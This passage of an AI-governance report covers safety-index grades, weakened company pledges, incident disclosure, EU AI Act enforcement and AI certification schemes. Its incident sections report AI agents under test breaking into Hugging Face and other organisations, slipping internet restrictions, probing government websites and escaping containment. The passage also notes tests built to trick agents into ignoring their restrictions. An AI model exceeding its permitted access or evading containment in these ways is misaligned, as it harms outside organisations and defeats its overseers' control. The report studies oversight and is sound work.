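The broadest regular assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. They also sent each company a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using absolute standards and choosing their own weights. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area scores, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0.

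| Company | Overall score and grade | Grade for safety framework | Seoul promise to publish one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | Published |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | Published |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | Published |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C- | Published |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.88 (D-) | D- | Signed, not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | Did not sign |
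| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | Published |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | Did not sign |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | Signed, not published |

(The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ overall and its tables a C.)

The overall grade is a poor measure of whether companies kept their promises, because it also covers matters such as benchmark results, military contracts and lawsuits over users' suicides. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence, so companies can lose credit for disagreeing with the organisation that runs the Index. The safety framework grade is a closer measure of the Seoul promise. xAI got a D for a published framework, and Z.ai got a D- without one. One reviewer thought xAI's thresholds were "effectively non-binding" because nobody in the company had clearly defined authority to act on them. Mistral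 and Z.ai still had no framework nearly 16 months after the deadline.

The grades have the same weakness as Wang and colleagues' scores. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true. It records, for example, that Anthropic and Meta describe their frameworks as substantially implemented, and that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's are still in progress. A company that reports candidly could look worse on this question than one that overstates its progress. Reviewers for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), had complained of a persistent gap between published frameworks and practice.

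The 2026 reviewers were most worried that companies were rewriting their promises. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Several of the new versions depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's, for instance, lets the company adjust its requirements in response to other developers' actions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

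### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, although it had promised the White House that it would publish one for each significant new model. In early April its head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a report when the model became generally available. When she spoke, people could already use the model in the free version of Google's chatbot. Google published a short report on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller account of the safety tests on 28 April.

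The disagreement was about when a model counts as released, which neither set of commitments defines. A company can reasonably argue for testing an unfinished model on a small group before writing a full report. That argument is much weaker once anyone with a free account can use the model, because those users face whatever risks the report would have described. If calling a model "experimental" is enough to postpone its report, each company can choose its own deadline.

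In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them, but told Time that it had given the model at issue to Britain's AI Security Institute only after releasing it. This was embarrassing but not a clear breach, because the Seoul text leaves the involvement of outsiders largely to the company.

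Google faced hardly any consequence more serious than the letter. The British government, which had collected the signatures, imposed no penalty. Google also remained a member of the Frontier Model Forum, which announced no action against it. Customers had no obvious reason to leave over a document that was a few weeks late.

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it. xAI published a report the following month, and the criticism may have helped. But the researchers were speaking for themselves. OpenAI as a company was in a weak position to complain because it had released GPT-4.1 without a report in April, on the grounds that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

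### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's change was more fundamental. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first such framework, and its central commitment was to stop training more capable models if the company's safeguards did not keep up with them. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. According to the Future of Life Institute, the new version replaces the old duties with recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not commit to following on its own.

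Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the developer that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic also said that one company acting alone could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards in the old policy.

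The race models by Han and colleagues support part of this argument, and the honest pledgers in them also drop precautions when a rival has not pledged. But with more than two companies, some competitor has nearly always promised less, so a company that is allowed to relax when others do will almost always have an excuse. The reviewers for the 2026 Index raised this objection about developers in general, and one said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

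It is hard to say whether Anthropic broke the commitment it made at Seoul to stop if safeguards fail. That commitment makes no exception for a race. But in the AGORA text, the clause that lets signatories change their approach covers all eight numbered commitments, including this one, and Anthropic explained its change publicly. So it seems to have followed the procedure for changing a commitment while giving up much of its purpose.

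Dropping the pledge openly has some merit, because outsiders are better off knowing that a company would abandon a pledge under pressure than being falsely reassured by it. The new policy also provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports, which the old promise to pause did not require. The Index reviewers urged Anthropic to restore the pledge but still rated its framework the best of the nine companies', at B-.

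Competitors had little standing to punish Anthropic, since the reviewers found that three of them had weakened their own pledges. No government that had sponsored the Seoul commitments imposed a penalty. There is no public sign that customers left over the change, and few could have noticed it from using the product. Anthropic's larger loss in early 2026 came from keeping a restriction. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company lost a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

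### Who reported the 2026 incidents

Reporting its own mistakes tests a developer's candour more than publishing a policy does, because the company may be the only one that knows about them. Few developers had promised to report much. In its answers for the 2026 Index, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Google DeepMind said in its framework that it would "aim to share" information with governments if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Anthropic had procedures for reporting within legal deadlines. The institute found no commitment from xAI or Mistral to notify governments.

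State laws filled only part of the gap. California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's law, due to take effect in 2027, generally allows 72 hours. But both laws define such incidents narrowly, mostly as deaths, injuries or harm from a catastrophic risk. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Neither definition might cover a model that breaks into another company's computers but hurts nobody.

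Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was the first to tell the public, on 16 July. According to OpenAI's own account, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. Independent investigators later examined the incident.

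On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest at least three months afterwards. Reuters reported a fourth disclosure in September. OpenAI disclosed one incident faster that month. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent got past restrictions on internet access on 20 September, and OpenAI had made this public by the 25th. But the Associated Press reported that OpenAI was also disclosing attempts its agents had made during the summer to probe US government websites.

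| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | The victim |
| Break-ins at three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Agent that got past internet restrictions | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI |

These delays don't prove that anyone hid anything, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. In the Hugging Face case, the first failure was that OpenAI did not notice its own agents attacking another company. A short delay can also mislead, because delays can be measured only for incidents that a company found and chose to publish. A developer that searches its old records and reports what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. Checking for unreported incidents would take an outsider with access to the records.

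Governments reacted more strongly to the Hugging Face break-in than they had to missing frameworks or weakened pledges. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in, and the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the industry. One likely reason is that the break-in had a victim, which noticed the harm and disclosed it before the company responsible knew what its agents had done.

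## The European Union's code of practice, 2025 to 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the European Union already had a law requiring developers to report serious incidents, and on 2 August it gained the power to enforce that law. Since August 2025, the AI Act, adopted in 2024, has imposed duties on every company that supplies the EU market with a general-purpose model, meaning one able to do many different tasks. These companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Companies that supply the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

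The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides it. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 13 independent experts wrote the code with input from over 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. Companies that decline to sign the code must still obey the Act.

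### Signing and withdrawing

Any company that provides a general-purpose model, or might do so in future, can join by emailing a form to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission asks that someone with the authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, sign the form. It names no other condition, so a company does not have to submit a safety framework, test results or evidence of its past conduct to join. According to the Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a signature signals only an "intent to adhere".

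A company may sign only some chapters and withdraw its signature at any time. The code appeared only three weeks before the duties began, so the AI Office gave the first signatories some leeway. It said that if they did not fully implement the code straight after signing, it would assume good faith and would not necessarily count this as a breach.

Joining the code is therefore about as easy as joining the White House and Seoul commitments, which were not legally binding. But a company that withdraws from the code still has to satisfy the AI Office that it complies with the Act, whereas a company that left those commitments owed nothing further.

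### What the safety chapter requires

The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter explains how to comply with EU copyright law. Both apply to providers in general. The safety and security chapter is much more demanding and applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

Under this chapter a company must write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office within five business days of finalising it. The framework explains how the company identifies risks, how much risk it will accept, what safeguards it will use and who is responsible. It must cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

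The company must also send the AI Office a report on each such model by the time it puts the model on the market. In the report, the company gives its evaluation results, describes its safeguards and justifies its conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one on time. These rules would have settled much of the argument over Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, because under the Act a commercial release counts even if it is free to users.

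The company must also engage qualified independent evaluators to test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early for evaluators and could not appoint any. After release, it must give some outside researchers free access to the model. Neither group checks whether the company follows its own framework. The chapter calls for outside assurance of the company's internal processes only where appropriate, so the AI Office learns about those processes mostly from the company.

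A signatory must also report serious incidents. The deadline for the first report runs from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyber-attack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
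| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The second row is broader than the American state laws, which might not cover a break-in that injures nobody. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, so its first report was due by 25 July if the break-in counted as serious.

Most of this material goes to the AI Office and stays there. A company must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only as far as that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. People outside the Commission may therefore know less about a signatory's compliance with the code than about its compliance with the Seoul promise, which required a public document.

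### What a signature earns

The main benefit of signing is a simpler relationship with the regulator. For signatories, the Commission focuses on monitoring whether they follow the code. A company that doesn't sign has to report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing each one with the code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, since the AI Office knows less about how the company works. A company that signs only some chapters gets this benefit only for those chapters.

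Signing the code does not protect a company from enforcement. The code is not legally binding, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes, but companies can use it to demonstrate compliance until European standards exist, in August 2027 or later. The Commission cannot fine a signatory merely for ignoring the code and has to establish a breach of the Act. The Act requires the Commission to consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine, so a company that has tried to comply may receive a lower one.

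Refusing to sign probably doesn't free a company from the code's requirements either. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, but only the code requires outside evaluators. Yet when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, met reporters in Lisbon in November 2026, she described the use of outside experts as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Mätzler's firm represents providers in dealings with the regulator. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he concludes from the AI Office's letters that it now expects providers either to have signed or to be complying with the three chapters some other way. If the AI Office holds to this, a company that refuses to sign will still have to do most of the same work and then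 prove that it is equivalent.

### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum except Meta. Cohere, IBM and Mistral also signed, as did smaller, mostly European firms such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. None of the best-known Chinese developers is on the list.

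Anthropic signed the code and said it matched principles of transparency, safety and accountability that the company had long supported. Google also signed, but warned that the code and the Act could slow AI in Europe, particularly if they departed from existing copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets. The safety chapter contained little that was wholly new for companies like these, since they had already published frameworks.

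Mistral missed the Seoul deadline and still had no public framework in the summer of 2026. If it has a model with systemic risk, the code obliges it to give a framework to the AI Office. That document would be confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it exists, or whether the law has succeeded where the pledge failed.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety, but called the other parts of the code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. It therefore has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. The choice shows a drawback of letting companies pick chapters, since each can accept the rules that trouble it least. In this case, though, xAI accepted the chapter that matters most for catastrophic risk, and a rule that made companies sign everything or nothing might have lost it altogether.

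Meta refused outright to sign the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also said it would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them. His complaint that the code goes beyond the Act has some merit, because the code is more specific in several places, including outside evaluation. But specific rules usually make it easier for a company to know whether it has complied, and a company that rejects them has to rely on its own reading of a vaguer law.

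### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office formed a Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs, on 30 January 2026. It announced the taskforce on 2 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Membership is voluntary and open only to companies that have signed the code. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reports that most signatories have joined.

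The Taskforce exists to help companies apply the code consistently. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office discussed how information about how people use a released model could supplement tests done before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The meeting also covered how to manage systemic risk and how web crawlers should treat content whose owners have reserved their rights.

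Signatories to the code do not decide who may sign or whether others comply. Companies send their forms to the AI Office, and the AI Act gives the Commission alone the power to supervise and enforce the duties the code covers. Signatories therefore cannot vote to keep out a rival or excuse an ally's breaches. They may still be able to steer the reading of vague clauses toward what they already do, as the Frontier Model Forum's members could with their advice on safety frameworks. Having a public official chair their discussions makes that less likely, though the companies know far more about their own models than the official does.

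### The AI Office's powers

For the first year the AI Office could talk to providers but not compel them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can require a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

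The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15 percent of it. Larger companies face a lower percentage but a larger maximum fine. For Meta, whose 2024 revenue was about $164.5 billion, 3 percent would be just under $5 billion.

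The Commission intends to use these powers gradually. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the AI Office's "first tool of choice" remains the technical compliance dialogue, in which staff question a provider about its practices and press for improvements. If that is not enough, the office can send a formal request for information and fine the provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can evaluate the model if the information still falls short.

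The procedure for fines was still unfinished in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart the five years, up to a limit of ten years, so a company could not escape a fine simply by drawing out an investigation. Companies would see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

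### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining its powers, on 24 August according to Mätzler or 29 August according to Mondaq. One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Virkkunen said it went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. A second set, on copyright and training data, went to about 20 recipients by her count. Mondaq reports more than 30, none of which had published the required summary or taken part in the informal dialogues.

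She also confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received requests, so the AI Office is questioning both signatories and non-signatories. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not ask some providers about safety because it had already been in close dialogue with them. Avoiding a request is a reward for cooperating, although a company could presumably have earned it without signing the code.

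The summer's break-ins then became the main subject. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and turned to formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the office asked about every instance in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. Independent experts on the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a 60-member advisory body, contributed questions.

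Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but that the reports did not give it a full picture. The office had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, a problem that a reporting duty cannot solve.

The companies also have a legal defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts the break-ins beyond the AI Office's reach. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the Commission's thinking argued instead that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption would also be harder to invoke for a model that was already on sale when the company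 tested it. If the lawyers are right, the Act is weakest during testing, when the incidents of 2026 occurred.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. There was still no public record of a fine or a restriction on a model under these rules.

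### How much the law adds to a signature

Statutory backing changes a company's decision about whether to join, because a company that stays outside the code risks a fine for ignoring the Act, while one that stays outside a voluntary pledge owes nothing. If full compliance would cost a company of Meta's size $50 million, a 1 percent chance of the maximum fine would be enough to make compliance worthwhile. If the likely fine were only a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to be 10 percent. These are modest probabilities, but a company may still believe that the AI Office will never act.

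Meta's experience gives some support to that view. Meta has stayed outside the code for more than a year without any publicly known penalty, while OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies under the most visible scrutiny, both signed. But the AI Office could not penalise anyone for most of that period, and Llama 4, Meta's main model when it refused to sign, has until August 2027 to comply because it came out in April 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic attracted attention because their models broke into other organisations' systems, so their cases do not show how the AI Office treats signatories in general. The Commission has not published a list of the companies it questioned, and it may have privately sent Meta the extra requests it warned refusers about.

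Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* predicted that the first months of enforcement would determine whether providers treated the code as a serious framework or "a voluntary gesture". So far the AI Office has done more than the sponsors of the earlier pledges did. It refused documents it found inadequate and demanded answers that a company can be fined for falsifying. It can make those demands of any provider, whether or not it has signed the code. But signatories have also accepted a detailed standard in advance, which would make it awkward for OpenAI, for example, to argue later that five days was too short a time to report an attack.

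Checking the answers is harder. In an open letter summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), three European policy organisations complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is preparing secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself. However, according to Agence Europe, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its powers took effect. They have to examine about ten developers whose own staff may not know what their agents are doing.

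## Certificates for companies that deploy AI, 2023 to 2026

Far too many companies use AI models in banks, hospitals and call centres for a regulator such as the EU's AI Office to question each one. A company that wants to show customers it uses AI carefully can pay a private assessor for a certificate.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the main standard for such certificates, in December 2023. It covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and controls it uses to govern its AI. Developers can also obtain the certificate.

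### From application to certificate

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to management systems of every kind, and ISO/IEC 42006, which added requirements for AI in 2025. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces the requirements clause by clause in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for its assessors.

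An applicant first proposes a scope, which sets out the activities, sites and AI systems that the certificate will cover. The certifier must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. Even so, a company could probably get a certificate that covers its customer service chatbot but not the software that screens its job candidates.

The certifier then asks whether the company considers any records, source code or raw data too sensitive to show. If the certifier can't do an adequate audit without them, the audit has to wait until the company arranges access.

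The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors read the company's documents to learn how it has designed its management system and whether it is ready for the second. In that stage, they check whether the company has put the system into practice and follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They interview staff, watch them work and examine a sample of records. LRQA, a certifier, promises in its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* to agree in advance with the company on the dates, the audit team and the parts of the business to visit. The company can object to particular auditors, and a guide normally accompanies each auditor.

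If the auditors find a major failing, the company must correct it and the certifier must verify the correction. For a minor failing, an acceptable plan is enough. Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision.

A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit in each of the first two years and for a full audit in the third. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says the surveillance audits cover only a sample of the standard's controls. The certifier can also visit at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint.

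A certifier must suspend the certificate of a company that persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or that refuses a scheduled audit. Most suspensions last no more than six months. If the company does not fix the problem by the certifier's deadline, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows it to exclude the failing part of the business.

### What the auditors don't examine

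Suppose an insurance company uses a language model to answer customers' questions about their policies. An auditor can confirm that someone assessed the risk of wrong answers, that the company set an accuracy target and that staff follow up complaints. But the required audit methods are interviews, observation and the review of records, so the auditor does not have to ask the model any questions. The company also chose its own accuracy target, which could be low.

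The rules require every certificate to state that it does not authorize the company to label its products or services as certified. A note in the rules adds that the audit does not check legal compliance. However, the audit team must include people who can trace signs of a serious incident to the part of the management system that failed.

A deployer may also have little control over the model it uses. It must tell its certifier about major changes to its management system, but a supplier could replace the model with a new version while the deployer's policies and staff stayed the same. The deployer might not have to report this, even if the new model made different mistakes.

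Certifying management processes can still do some good, and some studies found that ISO 14001 certification reduced factory pollution. But deployers, unlike those factories, don't have to publish regular figures on the harm they cause, so it will be hard to tell whether ISO/IEC 42001 reduces harm in the same way.

### Checking the certifiers

An accreditation body checks whether certifiers are competent and impartial. The main one for management systems is ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain. iTeh Standards, which sells standards documents, lists accreditation bodies among the users of ISO/IEC 42006. A certifier states on NABCB's checklist which of its own documents meets each clause, and the board's assessors record whether they agree.

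Under these rules, an auditor needs at least four years' work experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI. Until 2027, audit team leaders can count earlier information security audits in place of AI audits. Without this concession there might have been too few qualified leaders, but it means some early certificates depend on people who had led few or no AI audits.

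ISO/IEC 42006 also bars certifiers from selling their clients advice on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. Certifiers may assess whether an applicant is ready for the audit, but may not recommend specific solutions. In practice the difference can be small, because an applicant that is told where it falls short learns much of what a consultant would tell it. BSI (2025), a large certifier, offers an "advisory" assessment that points out gaps and weaknesses that could prevent certification. This is allowed if its only purpose is to settle the scope and the applicant's readiness.

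Certifiers can operate without accreditation. The Cloud Security Alliance reports considerable confusion about the difference between accredited and unaccredited certifiers, so a customer who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate needs to check whether the company that issued it is accredited.

### Testing the agent itself

Assessors for the AIUC-1 standard test how an AI agent behaves, which the ISO audit leaves out. An agent can take actions, such as issuing a refund or changing a booking, as well as answer questions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the standard in 2025. According to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*, the company's founders are Rune Kvist, an early employee of Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani, a former chief operating officer of METR.

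The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Schellman (2026), the first firm that AIUC authorized as an auditor, says that AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate, and that Schellman gathers evidence about the company's controls and writes the report. Sensiba, a later auditor with provisional accreditation, says the auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs.

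AIUC tests each agent in thousands of simulated situations based on real failures. Some are designed to trick the agent into ignoring its restrictions, and others to make it leak private data or invent facts. TecnoAndroid reports that AI helps run and analyse the tests and that people make the final check.

A large number of tests gives useful but limited assurance. If an agent passed 5,000 independent tests without a failure, one could be 95 percent confident that its failure rate in similar situations was below about 0.06 percent. At that rate, an agent that handled a million conversations would fail in about 600 of them. Ordinary customers are probably less challenging than the test cases, which would make the real rate lower. But an attacker who discovers a trick that the tests don't include may succeed every time.

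AIUC repeats the tests every quarter, and the full audit takes place once a year. If a software update introduces a fault at a random moment, and the next test is certain to catch it, the fault will last on average about six weeks under quarterly testing and six months under yearly testing.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the standard does not define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which of its products counts as one and which tools and data the assessment covers. He adds that some controls on safety and effects on society require judgement, and that vendors can satisfy them with documents alone. He therefore advises buyers to find out which agent, tools and model versions the assessors covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. He also recommends checking whether the vendor holds an ISO/IEC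 42001 certificate, because AIUC-1 covers the agent and the ISO standard covers the organisation that runs it.

### Paying for the test and insuring the result

AIUC also sells insurance for the agents it certifies. When AIUC launched, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would offer standards, audits and liability cover together. Kvist compared this to car safety, where independent bodies rather than manufacturers run crash tests.

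ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents for customer service and sales, was the first company to take out such a policy. In February 2026, AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) announced that the company's technology had gone through more than 5,000 simulations, and that "leading insurers" had used the results to decide on cover. The policy can cover, for example, losses when an agent gives a customer incorrect information.

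Insurance could make a test result matter more than a badge, as it could with INPO's evaluations of nuclear plants. It will probably take several years of claims to show whether certified agents cause smaller losses.

However, AIUC has several conflicting interests. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, so it earns more if more companies pass. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, whose income from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies.

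That reply is reasonable for frequent, modest losses such as mistaken refunds. It is less convincing for a rare disaster that costs far more than the policy pays out, or for harm that nobody can trace to the agent. Its strength also depends on how AIUC and the other insurers split each loss.

The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. According to a vendor's listing on AWS, an AIUC-1 auditor may not also help a client prepare. This removes one conflict of interest, but the auditor still has a reason to keep the client happy. Auditors and the companies they assess may also do other business with each other. Fieldguide (2026) announced in May that its agents had gained an AIUC-1 certificate after an audit by Schellman. Fieldguide sells software to audit firms, and its platform supports AIUC-1 audits.

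In October 2026 the US accountants' body AICPA joined AIUC in offering a certification of the business risks of AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell (2026) in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. AICPA has long experience of supervising assurance work and already governs SOC 2, a widely used report on a technology company's controls. Its involvement would reduce the conflict of interest most if it also had authority over AIUC's own tests.

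### Reusing evidence along the supply chain

A deployer often builds its product from parts that other companies supply. A hospital might buy a scheduling assistant from a software firm that rents a model from OpenAI. If all three have to assess everything themselves, they repeat the same tests, and the hospital may not have enough access to the model to test it properly.

The Appia Foundation aims to let companies reuse this evidence. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source software, launched it on 17 June with 13 members. The members include developers such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and large users of AI such as Mastercard and Siemens. Appia plans one set of specifications for requirements and guidance, and another for assessing whether a company meets them. These should turn general standards, including those from ISO and IEC, into criteria that an assessor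 can apply to a model, an application or a process.

When a supplier shows that it meets the relevant criteria, it passes its evidence to the customers that build on its work. In the hospital example, OpenAI would supply evidence about the model, the software firm would add evidence about the assistant, and the hospital would assess only how it used the product.

This saves work, but the evidence about a model may not apply to the product built on it. A model that safely answers questions can cause new problems once a software firm gives it access to patients' records and lets it send messages. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that evaluations increasingly need to disclose the system tested, the tools it could use and the methods used to draw out its abilities. Those details would let the software firm see how far the test conditions differed from its own product.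 If they are missing, a mistake in the original evaluation could carry over to every company that relies on it.

OpenAI describes Appia as part of a missing "trust layer" in which third parties check whether companies meet standards. Assessors will judge the products of the companies that helped found Appia, among others, so those founders have an interest in what the criteria require. Some other members would gain from a larger market for assessment. Nemko, for instance, sells testing services, and the chief executive of Armilla AI expects common criteria to make AI systems easier to insure. Appia publishes its specifications openly, which should at least help outsiders spot weak criteria. Joining Appia shows only that a company wants to take part in this work, since membership is not a certificate.

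### Admission to a commercial platform

A company that controls a marketplace can make approval a condition of selling there. In late 2026 ServiceNow, whose software many businesses use to manage internal work, announced an AI governance alliance with 11 founding members, including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and OpenAI. Customers can use its Super Intelligence Control Tower to find, monitor and control the AI agents in their organisation.

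The Paypers reports that partners' integrated products must pass qualification, certification and integration testing before ServiceNow lists them. It also reports plans for shared standards on agents' identities and safety guardrails. ServiceNow can close off a route to customers by refusing to list a product that fails, a sanction that a standards body lacks.

The platform can also help control agents after admission. Okta, another founding member, contributes a "kill switch" that blocks new access requests from an agent acting outside its intended scope. The switch can limit damage within minutes, whereas an auditor may not return for months. But it works only on agents whose access the system controls, and it doesn't establish that an agent is safe.

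ServiceNow judges these products and also sells some of them, since it markets joint offerings with selected partners. It therefore has a reason to reject products that would embarrass it and a reason to approve products that would sell well. Its certificate applies to a product and its integration with the platform, so OpenAI's or Anthropic's place in the alliance is little evidence of how either company develops its models.

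| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | ServiceNow's alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the assessment | Management processes | An agent and the controls around it | A product that works with the platform |
| Assessor | A certifier | AIUC and an auditor | ServiceNow |
| Oversight of the assessor | An accreditation body, if the certifier is accredited | AIUC accredits the auditors | None reported |
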